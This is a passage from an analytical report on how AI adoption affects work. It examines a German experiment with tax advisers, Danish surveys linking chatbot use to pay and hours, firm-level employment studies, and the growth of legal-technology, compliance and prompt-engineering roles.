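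Regulated fees are probably not the whole reason, though. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a European Central Bank study of euro-area firms. Firms that used AI significantly expected stronger turnover growth than other firms, but wage expectations hardly differed. Most of these firms can set their own prices, and the heavy users expected to raise theirs by about 0.85 points more than non-users. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because firms that use AI heavily may already have been doing better.

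### Training, AI tools and career plans

The rise of about 5 points in training plans, from 76%, may partly reflect planned spending on software. The survey question asked whether the firm was planning "investments or further training on automation topics", so an owner who meant to buy ChatGPT licences and train nobody could also answer yes. Among those who answered a further question about the type of training, 46% planned specialised courses and 38% general further training. Brüll and colleagues estimated an effect of 1.7 points on specialised courses and found no significant effect on general training.

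Plans to use AI tools rose most, by 9.4 points. The paper gives two sets of estimates here, one from 1,408 respondents and one from 301, and does not explain the difference. The 9.4-point figure probably comes from the smaller sample, where the effects are larger overall. If so, the control group had only about 75 people, and the true effect could be much smaller. The question also didn't specify a date, so respondents could truthfully say they planned to use AI tools and then do nothing for years.

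Respondents put their chance of changing occupation at about 11% on average, and the information raised it by 1.38 percentage points, or an eighth. This may not mean that they want to escape automation. Those who described a next step mentioned politics, consulting and finance director posts, though some mentioned retirement or a craft. German tax advisers also often qualify as auditors after some years, which lets them offer clients more services. The information made respondents more likely to see automation as an opportunity, so few seem to have taken the official scores as a warning to leave.

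### From plans to AI adoption

Respondents who did not know the AI tools made for tax advisers could ask for a link to a page about them. In the control group 80.88% clicked, which left little room for an increase, and the estimated effect of the information was 2.4 percentage points. Clicking is also free and quick, while adopting a tool means paying for a subscription and spending weeks changing how the office works.

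The experiment did not record whether these firms later bought such tools. Brüll and colleagues cite a study of other German firms, Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025), as evidence that firms eventually carry out their stated adoption plans. Menkhoff gave randomly chosen firms information about documented productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry used it. The information raised beliefs about AI's potential. Among firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, it also made AI adoption more likely one year later.

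This applies well to tax advisers, since someone who runs a small office can usually decide alone what software to buy, but it is narrower than a general rule that firms do what they say. Menkhoff also found that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it. Tax firms have less freedom to cut prices, so their owners can keep more of the gain from AI.

National totals also suggest that firms' plans to adopt AI have some predictive value. According to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 27% of German companies used AI in mid-2024 and another 17.5% planned to do so in the coming months. If all of them had done so and no others had started, the share would have reached 44.5%. It was 41% a year later and 54.5% the year after that, as osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business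 Sector* reports from later ifo surveys. In the United States, too, expected and actual use had moved closer together by late 2025, according to a study that TechInformed describes. However, totals cannot show whether the firms that planned to adopt AI are the ones that did, and none of this evidence concerns hiring.

### Job adverts in the summer of 2025

To check hiring directly, Brüll and colleagues linked their respondents, nearly all of whom consented, to Germany's largest collection of job adverts, which the Federal Employment Agency compiles from several platforms. Between April and August 2025, 1.3% of the control group posted a vacancy. The estimated effect of the information was 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.50.

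This interval allows for anything from a fall of about 15% in the share of firms that advertise to a rise of 38% (0.50 divided by 1.3), although Brüll and colleagues say that it excludes even moderate effects. The lower limit matters more to anyone worried about displacement, and it looks fairly reassuring if the interval is right.

It may well be too narrow. The analysis covers 1,408 respondents, and 1.3% of them is about 18, of whom only four or five would be in the control group. A plain comparison based on so few adverts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so it could not rule out that the information had doubled the share of firms advertising or cut it to almost zero.

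The 1.3% share is also surprisingly low. If a firm of nine hires 13.58% of its staff over three years, about one firm in seven should hire someone in any four months. Either most of these firms recruit in ways that the collection does not cover, or the linkage missed their adverts, or they hire far less than they plan. In each case, the adverts measure hiring poorly. The timing is also a problem, because someone who answered the survey in November 2024 had five months to advertise before the count began.

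### Possible reasons for unchanged hiring plans

Brüll and colleagues interpret the unchanged plans as a sign that employers aren't considering staff cuts in the near term. A simpler possible explanation is that the information was too weak to change their plans. An owner who used to think software could do 60% of a clerk's work, and now thinks 70%, need not change her staffing plan, which may already have allowed for a good deal of automation. The experiment measures how a modest change in belief affects plans, so it doesn't show that hiring will stay the same once software actually does the work.

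If the information did matter, one explanation is that new tasks take up the time that software frees. The training plans and the wide agreement on quality assurance fit this explanation, but the expected growth in revenue per hour fits less well. When the fee for a tax return is fixed, checking the software's figures brings in no extra revenue, so employers who thought checking would take up all the freed time would have little reason to expect revenue per hour to rise.

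A shortage of staff is another plausible reason. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and about two for every unemployed tax adviser. A firm that cannot find a clerk can let software do some of the missing person's work and still hire the next good applicant. It also has good reason to keep staff it could not replace, and regular AI users did lower their dismissal plans. However, Brüll and colleagues point out that such a shortage should have pushed wages up considerably. The control group did plan a wage increase of 6.28% within a year, but the information added almost nothing to it. Some people in the trade doubt that there is a shortage. Florian D. Weber, the host of Haufe's *Podcast zu Fachkräftemangel in der Steuerberatung*, argues in it that the problem does not exist. The vacancy figures are better evidence than a podcast, though they predate the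 survey.

The fee schedule helps to explain unchanged hiring only if there is also a staff shortage. The productivity effect relies on falling prices to bring in clients, so if the law keeps prices up, a firm can grow only if clients are already waiting. Clients are likely to be waiting where firms have turned them away for lack of staff, and faster clerks can then serve them. Without waiting clients, fixed fees would give an owner more reason to cut staff, because she could keep the whole saving.

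The fee regulation, the *Steuerberatervergütungsverordnung*, also lets an adviser and a client agree in text form on a different fee instead of the statutory one, according to Boorberg's legal commentary of the same name. DWS Medien's *Vergütungsvereinbarung* is a model contract that replaces the statutory fee with an hourly rate. Under such a contract, software that saves time reduces the client's bill unless the adviser raises the rate.

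The government also raises statutory fees from time to time. On 1 July 2025 it raised fees that depend on the sums involved by 6% on average, and payroll and hourly fees by about 9%, according to *Änderung der StBVV zum 1. Juli 2025*, a notice from the Cologne chamber of tax advisers (Steuerberaterkammer Köln). The draft regulation published by the Bundestag put the cost at about €462 million. Every group in the experiment faced the same increase, so it cannot explain the differences between them. But the question about revenue per hour did not mention AI, so some respondents may have included higher fees in their answers.

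Some owners said they still hired clerks because clients want to deal with a person. This explains well why clerks with a score of 100% still have jobs, but it is less clear whether it explains why plans did not change. Brüll and colleagues do not say how many respondents mentioned it.

Slow adjustment explains some of the evidence. Four months is a short time for a firm to change how it recruits, and tax firms may be slow to benefit from software. Haufe's *Warum Software allein noch keine digitale Kanzlei schafft* describes firms that have invested in AI and automation but lose the benefit because they keep their old routines. However, the short period can explain only the job adverts, because the hiring plans ran to 2027 and also showed no detectable change.

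A staff shortage, new tasks and clients' wish for personal contact would each lead a firm to buy software and keep its staff, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would require records of the hours spent on checking, the posts a firm cannot fill and the clients it turns away. None of the published comparisons separates firms with unfilled posts from fully staffed ones. Later records of hiring and pay would at least show whether firms followed their plans. Brüll and colleagues registered 31 May 2026 as the study's end date, but the registry has no follow-up results, so the job adverts from the summer of 2025 are still the latest evidence of what these firms did.

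## Danish workers: the new tasks they report and their pay and hours

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish employees what chatbots had already changed in their jobs, then looked up their pay and hours in official records. By late 2024, a noticeable minority had new tasks, but on average neither pay nor hours had changed measurably.

### Two surveys linked to official records

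In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Statistics Denmark, which can write to every resident's official digital mailbox, invited 115,000 people to answer questions about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teaching, journalism, law, accounting, financial advice, marketing, human resources, software development, IT support, customer support and clerical office work. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed the 2024 survey.

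More than a fifth of the people invited in 2024 completed the survey, a far higher response rate than in the German experiment. Everyone who finished entered a lottery, and the researchers randomly varied the prize between 1,000 and 10,000 kroner to see whether reluctant respondents differed from willing ones. Larger prizes attracted more people, and the additional respondents used chatbots about as much as the others, so the survey is less likely to have reached mainly enthusiasts. But even the largest prize raised the response rate by only about three percentage points, so the comparison provides little evidence about most of the people who didn't respond.

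The Danish tax authorities compile monthly records of pay, hours and occupation for every job in the country. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to these records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

### How many people have new tasks

The survey asked whether chatbots had increased the respondent's workload, and offered three answers: more of the same tasks, new types of tasks, or no. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools, about 8% reported new types of tasks and 5% reported more of the same. Where employers promoted the tools, about 17% or 18% reported new types of tasks. The table shows how the share reporting new tasks varied with what the employer did.

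| What the employer does | Workers who have used chatbots at work | Users who report new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three below | 41% | 8% |
| Encourages use | 76% | 12% |
| Provides a company chatbot | 57% | 11% |
| Offers training | 69% | 16% |
| All three | 93% | 18% |

When employers promote use, more workers become users, so the gap is wider among all workers than among users alone. Roughly 5% of all workers have new tasks where the employer does nothing, and 17% where it does all three.

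Employers did not choose these measures at random, and the measures may be a result of new tasks rather than a cause. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest, for example, that a firm might offer training because it has already given its staff new duties. But the link between encouragement and new tasks hardly weakens when they control for the firm's age, size and productivity and for the tasks each worker does. The link is stronger when they measure encouragement by coworkers' reports, so it can't be explained only by people with new tasks being more likely to remember encouragement.

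About 4% of workers who don't use chatbots said chatbots had created extra work for them. Among teachers who don't use them, the share was 10%, and the extra work was mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A school would still have this work if it decided not to adopt the technology.

As worded, the question probably misses some new tasks. Someone who spends two hours less on drafting and two hours more on checking has a new task but the same workload, and could truthfully answer no. The question also counts tasks that are new only to the respondent. Some respondents mentioned meeting customers, or taking over a colleague's work because they now had time for it. Depending on the occupation, 53% to 91% of the new tasks were directly connected with AI.

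### Sorting the new tasks

Respondents with new tasks described them in their own words. Two coders divided the answers and each checked a random sample of the other's work, and they agreed almost completely. They put tasks unrelated to AI in a separate category and sorted the rest into six categories, which form three groups.

| Group | Share of AI-related new tasks | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
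| Generating content | about 42% | Ideas, first drafts, analysis of data | Marketing professionals prompt a chatbot to produce product descriptions |
| Oversight | about 35% | Quality review, ethics and compliance | Teachers look for homework that AI has written |
| Integration | about 26% | Fitting AI into the workplace | Software developers fine-tune a coding assistant with examples from their own projects |

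The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because some tasks belong in two categories. When lawyers write their organisation's rules for using AI, for example, the task counts as both integration and compliance.

The largest group of AI-related tasks is also the least clearly new. Marketing departments wrote product descriptions long before chatbots existed, so a person who now prompts a chatbot for them is using a new tool for an old task. Getting usable text may take skill, but the product is the same as before. Excluding this group leaves roughly 60% of the AI-related tasks.

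Checking homework for AI-written text is clearly a new task, since nobody had to do it before students had chatbots. But it doesn't give students any more teaching, so it is closer to maintenance work than to a productive new task.

Humlum and Vestergaard think the large share of integration work reflects an early phase. Once an organisation has written its first AI policy, for example, it only has to revise it. But integration work could continue for years if the tools keep changing and firms have to rebuild their routines each time.

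These figures are far lower than those in the German survey, where 89% of the control group marked quality assurance as an area that automation had created. In Denmark, even where the employer promotes chatbots in all three ways, only about 6% of users (35% of 18%) would have a new oversight task if each person with new tasks named just one. The two surveys used different questions. The German owners chose from a list and answered for their trade, while the Danish employees answered for their own jobs and had to name the tasks themselves, which they did only if their workload had grown. The gap suggests that many people can agree that a kind of work has become relevant even if few have had it added to their own jobs.

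### What people do with the time they save

Chatbot users reported saving an average of about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The average was 0.7% for teachers and 6.1% for marketing professionals. These figures are rough because respondents chose from broad answers such as "more than an hour per day", which the researchers counted as 90 minutes.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked people what they expected to do if a chatbot saved them time on a task. About 85% expected to move the time to other tasks, about 30% expected to do more of the same task, and fewer than 10% expected to take more breaks or more leisure. The paper presents the 85% as what users who save time do, but the answers describe intentions. Respondents could choose several answers, and some may have been reluctant to choose breaks or leisure.

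The 85% figure suggests that most of the saved time stays within the working day, but the "other tasks" that fill it can be old ones. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster might spend the saved time talking to parents, which was already part of the job.

### Pay and hours before and after ChatGPT

Chatbot users earn more than other people in the same occupation. After adjusting for age, sex and experience, users whose employers encourage chatbot use earn about 9% more than non-users who get no encouragement, and users without encouragement earn about 4% more than that same group. These gaps existed before ChatGPT. Workers who were already earning more took up chatbots, much as better-paid workers took up computers in the 1980s.

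The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups changes. Suppose that before ChatGPT's release, workers who later used it earned 109 kroner for every 100 that non-users earned. If they still earn 109 two years later, the estimated effect is zero, and if they earn 112, it is about 3%. The method relies on the assumption that the two groups' pay would have changed in the same way without chatbots.

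Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects of chatbots larger than 2% on earnings and on recorded hours. They also found no detectable change in earnings in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day, saved more than an hour a day or had new AI-related tasks. Collective agreements set most Danish teachers' pay centrally, while software developers negotiate theirs with their employer. The results for the two groups were similar, so rigid pay scales cannot fully explain the lack of change. When asked, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

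The 2% limit is uncertain because of how the researchers adjusted for earlier pay growth. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT launched, so the researchers subtracted a separate trend for users. They estimated this trend over the whole period, including the two years after the launch, so it can absorb part of an effect that builds up gradually. The month-by-month comparison, which does not subtract the trend, gives a safer limit of 3%, which still rules out large changes in pay.

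The limit also applies to the average user, and the estimate for people with new tasks is less precise because there are fewer of them. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they make up 8.4% of all workers, which would be about 2,000 respondents. The study might not detect a pay advantage for them even if it were as large as the 1.8% that Autor and colleagues estimated for new job titles in the United States.

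Official records of hours also have a weakness, because they probably miss unpaid work, such as when an employee stays late to check a chatbot's output.

### Do the new tasks raise the demand for labour?

Humlum and Vestergaard see their results as support for the theory that new tasks reinstate demand for labour. They argue that employers are adapting to AI by reorganising tasks instead of changing the total amount of work they pay for. The survey establishes that people have new tasks, but neither employment nor total pay grew faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots than elsewhere.

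New tasks could still be offsetting a loss of old ones, but the amounts are too small to tell. Users save about 3% of their hours, and about 60% of the workers surveyed are users, so chatbots save roughly 1.8% of all hours. If employers had cut all those hours and nobody had gained a new task, total hours worked would have fallen by about 1.8%, but the comparison of workplaces rules out only effects larger than 2%. The unchanged total is therefore consistent with new tasks filling all of the saved time or none of it. To tell which, the survey would have had to ask how many hours people spend on their new tasks.

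Unchanged pay is easier to explain. Autor and Thompson argue that a task raises pay if few people can do it. A clerk who checks a chatbot's letter could have written the letter herself, so checking it takes no new expertise. Some integration work probably requires scarce knowledge, but integration makes up only about a quarter of the AI-related tasks, and few workers have any AI-related tasks.

### Changes of occupation

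Official records do show that, since the launch of ChatGPT, chatbot users have been more likely than non-users to change occupation. By December 2024, users were doing more work in their latest occupation than non-users, by the equivalent of about four full-time jobs per 100 users. The two groups had not been diverging in this way before the launch.

The pattern was strongest in IT support, weaker among office clerks, and absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training. Chatbots may therefore help people enter jobs for which they lack some of the usual knowledge. But people may also turn to chatbots because they are new to a job, and the survey asked about use in late 2024, after many of the moves. Humlum and Vestergaard accept both explanations. Employer encouragement made little difference, so the pattern seems to depend more on the individual worker than on the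 firm.

The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. About three of the 12 points came from moving into an occupation with higher average pay. Much of the 12 points may have nothing to do with AI, because people often move for better pay and most of the comparison group had not changed occupation. A comparison with people who changed occupation without using chatbots would be more informative.

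The 2024 survey sampled people who were working in one of the 11 occupations that June, so it can show who moved into these occupations but misses anyone who had already lost such a job and left. To include people who left, the researchers used official records to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces continuously from January 2021 to November 2022, whether or not they later left. Where employers encouraged chatbots, these workers' hours changed in the same way as at other workplaces, and they were no more likely to leave their occupation. This is good evidence that employers who encouraged chatbots had not begun to push out existing staff by the end of 2024.

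### Fewer young workers, with or without chatbots

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the Danish occupations, including software development, law and marketing, as it did in exposed occupations in the United States. Across all 11 occupations, this age group made up about 8% of employment in October 2022, and its share had fallen about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger fall in beginners' share at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where one would expect it if chatbots were replacing beginners. They rule out a difference larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so the difference could account for at most about 0.14 points of the fall (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of it. They conclude that adopting firms did not drive the decline.

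Chatbots could have contributed more than 0.14 points, because the calculation assumes that they had no effect where employers did not encourage their use. In the 2025 version of the study, 47% of workers without encouragement had used chatbots at work, compared with 83% of those with it.

Employers may also have reacted to AI before using it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible cause of the decline, alongside the state of the economy. An employer who expects software to do a junior employee's work in two years has a reason not to hire one now. If such expectations led employers with and without chatbots to cut hiring of young people equally, the gap between them would stay the same and difference-in-differences would show no effect.

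The researchers give several reasons to think that effects common to both groups are small. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. In the researchers' theoretical model, adopters affect other workers only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. These points make a large general loss of work unlikely, but they don't rule out a freeze on junior hiring, because older workers can keep the total steady and the survey did not reach people who never got a first job. The model also leaves out employers who act on a forecast.

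### Danish firms up to late 2025

Humlum and Vestergaard have not published a later survey round. In 2024, people mostly used AI by typing a request and working with the answer, so Humlum and Vestergaard's model assumes that chatbots affect output only when a worker uses them. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, have since become common. They could take over whole tasks and leave people with more checking, so the number of new tasks and the absence of an effect on hours may not carry over to 2026.

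Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, followed firms for another year and found a less reassuring result in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. They extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 into the following years and measured how far its actual employment departed from that trend. They then compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 6% below its trend relative to the comparison firms, and by late 2025 it was about 11% below.

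Employment at firms that adopted AI was 11% below trend because they hired fewer people, not because they dismissed a tenth of their staff. For example, a firm that was on course to grow from 50 to 60 employees would have about 53 instead. Adoption did not affect wages. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopters was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the gap was larger among young university graduates.

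The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which were about 15% below trend by late 2025. Larger adopters stayed on trend but shifted employment from exposed occupations to others. Most of the German tax firms are small too, and their owners did not change their hiring plans when they learned that more of the work could be automated. The Danish result suggests that small firms may still hire less once they use AI, even if they do not plan to.

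Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their method has an obvious weakness, because they fit the trends to two years of data and extend them for almost three. If adopters were growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, for instance because of the recovery from the pandemic, a return to normal growth would also produce a steadily widening gap. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends closely before 2023, but this is weak support, since the researchers estimated the trends from those same years. The concentration in exposed occupations is better evidence that AI contributed to the gap, because a general slowdown would be less likely to affect mainly those jobs.

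The two Danish studies have different results even for the period they both cover, but they compare different groups. The central bank's economists compare early adopters with firms that reported no AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 with workplaces that didn't, where almost half the workers used them anyway. Some of the first group had probably only just begun encouraging them. Humlum and Vestergaard also surveyed individual workers, so large workplaces count for more in their results, and many of their respondents are teachers and clerks in the public sector. An effect limited to small firms that started early could easily disappear in their averages.

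AI has barely affected total employment in Denmark, although 59% of firms use it, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, infers that the people these firms would otherwise have hired found work elsewhere. She also says that AI could lead to new businesses and job roles. But those people may have gone into ordinary jobs, so stable employment is not evidence that new tasks replaced the lost ones.

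Results from other European countries are closer to Humlum and Vestergaard's. Banque de France's *Generative AI* finds that French firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that AI raises labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. They also find that workers at adopting firms earn more, whereas neither Danish study found an effect on pay.

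None of these later studies asked workers about new tasks. Job adverts offer an indirect check, because employers who create tasks should start to ask for different skills. The consultancy PwC (2026) compared Danish adverts from 2019 and 2025 and found that the skills employers requested had changed only slightly more in occupations with greater exposure to AI (a correlation of 0.07). But adverts mostly describe jobs for new recruits, so they can miss new tasks that existing employees take on, such as checking a chatbot's drafts.

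## Legal technology, compliance, prompt engineering and quality assurance as sources of work

German tax advisers identified four kinds of work that automation had created in their profession, and some Danish employees said they did similar work. Neither survey measured how many hours this work takes, but job adverts, pay surveys and measurements of working time give a rough idea.

People who expect this work to replace lost tasks can argue that firms will produce more when output is cheaper, and will then need people to adapt the software to the firm, instruct it, check its output and take responsibility for the results. Sceptics reply that there is too little of this work, that much of it will end once the tools are in place or have improved, and that software can do a good part of it too. These objections are stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

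Most of the work is added to existing occupations. Hatton and Lowney's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* uses data from Lightcast, a company that collects job adverts. In the first quarter of 2026, specialised AI occupations made up only 0.3% of adverts and 7% of what Lightcast counts as AI adoption. Existing occupations that had added AI skills made up the other 93%.

### Legal technology

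Building legal technology is a very different job from using it. A builder might turn a firm's standard contract and its lawyers' usual objections into a program that marks up the other side's draft, while a user only uploads the draft and reads the result.

Law firms need people to build AI tools for them because a general chatbot lacks information about their contracts, clients and habits. Many call these people legal engineers. In Morgan Lewis' *Demand for Legal Engineers Skyrockets in the AI Age* (2026), the law firm's chief AI officer says they work alongside lawyers on client matters and turn legal judgement into repeatable workflows. In August 2026 the Canadian firm Osler was looking for a lawyer to design and build AI agents, according to The Logic (2026). Another advert sought a lawyer to advise colleagues on adopting AI. Some people do both. Chaudhry writes from his own experience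 in *The rise of the Legal Engineer* (2026) that building tools is only part of the job.

*New-law job titles are outpacing the market*, an analysis by the legal hiring platform Legal.io, found that adverts for jobs combining law with technology, product or process grew by 99% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while all adverts on the platform grew by 61%. Adverts for legal engineers increased more than tenfold, and about half of them were for senior or leadership posts. But all the jobs combining law with these fields still made up only 2.4% of adverts, up from roughly 2% a year earlier.

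The platform's *News Digest* (2026) reports 1,123 adverts in the group in the first half of 2026. If the group had grown only as fast as the platform, it would have had about 910, so the shift towards legal technology amounts to a little over 200 adverts. Some of those may be duplicates, because the platform counts postings rather than confirmed vacancies.

Job titles are a poor guide to this work. Software companies advertise for legal engineers and implementation consultants, while law firms prefer terms such as "practice innovation". The newsletter Brainyacts compared three adverts for such roles and concluded that they described three different jobs. One, from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, offered $177,000 to $218,000. Directors of AI can earn more. Bloomberg Law counted at least 16 top firms offering between $200,000 and more than $440,000, according to *News Digest*.

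Smaller organisations are more likely to buy a tool than to employ someone who builds one. An expert interviewed in Law360's *AI Boom Gives Rise To In-House Legal Engineers* considers an in-house legal engineer an obvious investment, but suspects that many companies lack the budget. A German tax firm with nine employees is in a similar position, and can buy two tools named in the questionnaire by Brüll and colleagues. Taxy.io answers tax questions from specialist literature, and an assistant from the software company DATEV helps with legal research. The suppliers employ the people who build these tools, while advisers and clerks in the tax office take on legal technology as an added duty.

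Even a firm that employs someone to build legal tools usually saves more work than it creates. For example, a legal engineer might spend 40 hours a week on tools that save 100 lawyers one hour each, so the firm saves 100 hours of work and creates 40. If the tools saved much less than 40 hours, the firm would have little reason to employ the engineer, unless the tools also improved the work or attracted clients. Legal technology can therefore offset lost tasks only if the firm finds more legal work to do.

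Harrison Barnes' *Law Firms Are Chasing AI-Fluent Attorneys Who Can Prove Value*, a recruiter's summary of industry data, reports that American law firms' hiring from other firms rose by 16.4% in 2025 and that demand for legal services grew faster than in any year since the global financial crisis. But people hired from other firms already have experience, so the hiring figure is not evidence about beginners.

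AI is also making legal tools easier to build, so more people can build them and each one takes fewer hours. Osler wanted a lawyer to build its agents, which suggests that the work no longer requires a professional programmer. Law firms will probably need people to maintain such tools for years, because their contracts and the law keep changing. But there are few such jobs, and most suit experienced lawyers better than the clerks and juniors whose tasks the tools take over.

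### Compliance

Several AI laws now create tasks by requiring organisations to do things they would not otherwise have done. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describe the most recent American ones. In the table, frontier developers are companies that train the most advanced AI models.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Start |
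|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also assess risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as screening job applicants | Suppliers and users of the systems | Suppliers manage risks and keep documentation; users assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs | Originally August 2026 for most uses; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months |
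| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Commission an independent audit every year | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

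One line in a statute can require several tasks. To report an incident within 72 hours, a company needs people who watch for incidents, decide whether an event counts as one, collect the evidence and write to the authority. Some of them have to be available at weekends. An annual audit creates work for the auditors and for the employees who prepare the records.

The three American laws apply to very few companies, so they create few jobs directly. If 20 developers each hired 100 people to comply, for example, that would be 2,000 jobs. The European rules for high-risk systems could create far more work, because they also cover ordinary employers, banks and public authorities that use these systems. However, the Commission proposed to delay those rules.

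Many organisations already do some of this work as part of AI governance, the procedures that control how they use AI. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance. The share among all organisations is probably lower, because those that answer such a survey are likely to employ privacy staff already. Privacy, legal, security and IT departments share the work. IAPP gives the common example of organisations that add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments, which means more work for the staff who already complete them.

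These figures do not measure how many people do AI governance work, and job adverts are only indirect evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 0.05% of US job adverts in 2025 listed skills in AI ethics, governance or regulation. Other figures in the report imply about 39 million adverts in total, so that share would be roughly 20,000 adverts. Many were probably for lawyers, security staff or managers who would spend only part of their time on AI.

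In the technology sector, median pay was $205,000 in legal and compliance roles and $221,000 in technical AI governance roles, according to IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. Such high pay suggests that few people have these specialist skills so far. The pay advantage may fade as more people acquire them, as with new job titles in the American census.

A cybersecurity survey in the magazine Intelligent CISO found that 30% of organisations adding roles had taken on AI governance analysts. The share that said regulation affected their hiring rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026. New laws alone probably don't explain so large a rise in one year, and a different sample or question wording may account for part of it.

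Software can draft a risk assessment or an incident report, so AI may well reduce the hours that each compliance duty takes. It is less likely to take over the whole duty, because the EU rules require users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Better software would not remove that requirement. Compliance is the only one of the four kinds of work in which the law can reserve a task for people.

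Changes in the law can also remove compliance work. A firm that hires someone to prepare for high-risk duties has less reason to do so if the legislature delays those duties by 16 months, and no reason if it repeals them. Staffing can also fall while the rules remain in place. ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, reports in its State of Privacy 2026 survey that the median privacy team had five members, down from eight a year earlier, though different organisations may have answered in the two years.

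Sceptics are right that there is little of this work. Whether it lasts depends more on politics than on technology, so it is a risky basis for a career plan. Compliance is valuable mainly because it prevents harm to other people, which can justify the work even if it adds little to output or employment.

### Prompt engineering

Prompt engineers write and test instructions for AI systems. The job title became famous in early 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. In February, a *Washington Post* article, noted in the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Tech's hottest new job* (2023), presented it as a job that required no coding. *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000* (Thier, 2023) reported that the AI company Anthropic was advertising for a "prompt engineer & librarian" at $175,000 to $335,000 a year. Anthropic's advert, *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, described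 the field as "arguably less than 2 years old" and sought someone to discover and document what works.

Job seekers' interest in prompt engineering peaked quickly. People Matters cites figures that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained from the job site Indeed. Searches for the role rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million by April, then settled at 20 to 30 per million. These figures do not show how many such jobs existed.

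Employers never created many prompt engineering jobs. For *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) collected LinkedIn adverts from 60 countries on 7 April 2025 for prompt engineers and four established data and AI occupations. Only 72 of the 20,662 adverts, or about 0.35%, were for prompt engineers. Their share of all jobs would be far smaller, because the sample covers only data and AI occupations. The search required the exact title, so it missed people who do the same work under another name. Vu and Oppenlaender chose the date because AI agents were not yet common and people still wrote most prompts by hand, and they consider it a likely peak for the title.

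In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, prompt engineer ranked second from bottom among the new roles their companies were considering, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. In *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025), an economist at Indeed said prompt engineering was a useful skill but "not an entire title".

The job title "prompt engineer" still exists, but the work has changed. In 2023, newspapers promised that the job would not require coding. In spring 2026, Anthropic, one of the best-known employers of prompt engineers, advertised a position called *Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals* at $320,000 to $405,000. It required at least five years of software engineering, and much of the work consisted of building tests of how well the company's models perform, which is a form of quality assurance.

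"Prompt engineer" remained a rare job title, but demand for the skill grew quickly. About 1,400 US job adverts mentioned prompt engineering in 2023, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025). The number reached 6,152 in 2024 and 22,227 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, though the 2025 figure was still only about one advert in 1,750. Adverts that mentioned "context engineering", a newer term for choosing what information a model receives, rose from 9 to 703 in a year.

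Prompt engineering is usually part of another job. Jules White, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Fields (2026) that many people effectively do this work as data analysts, data scientists or AI agent engineers. *The Generative AI Job Market* (Hatton, Magrini and Milde, 2025) found that job adverts outside IT asking for generative AI skills increased ninefold between 2022 and 2024.

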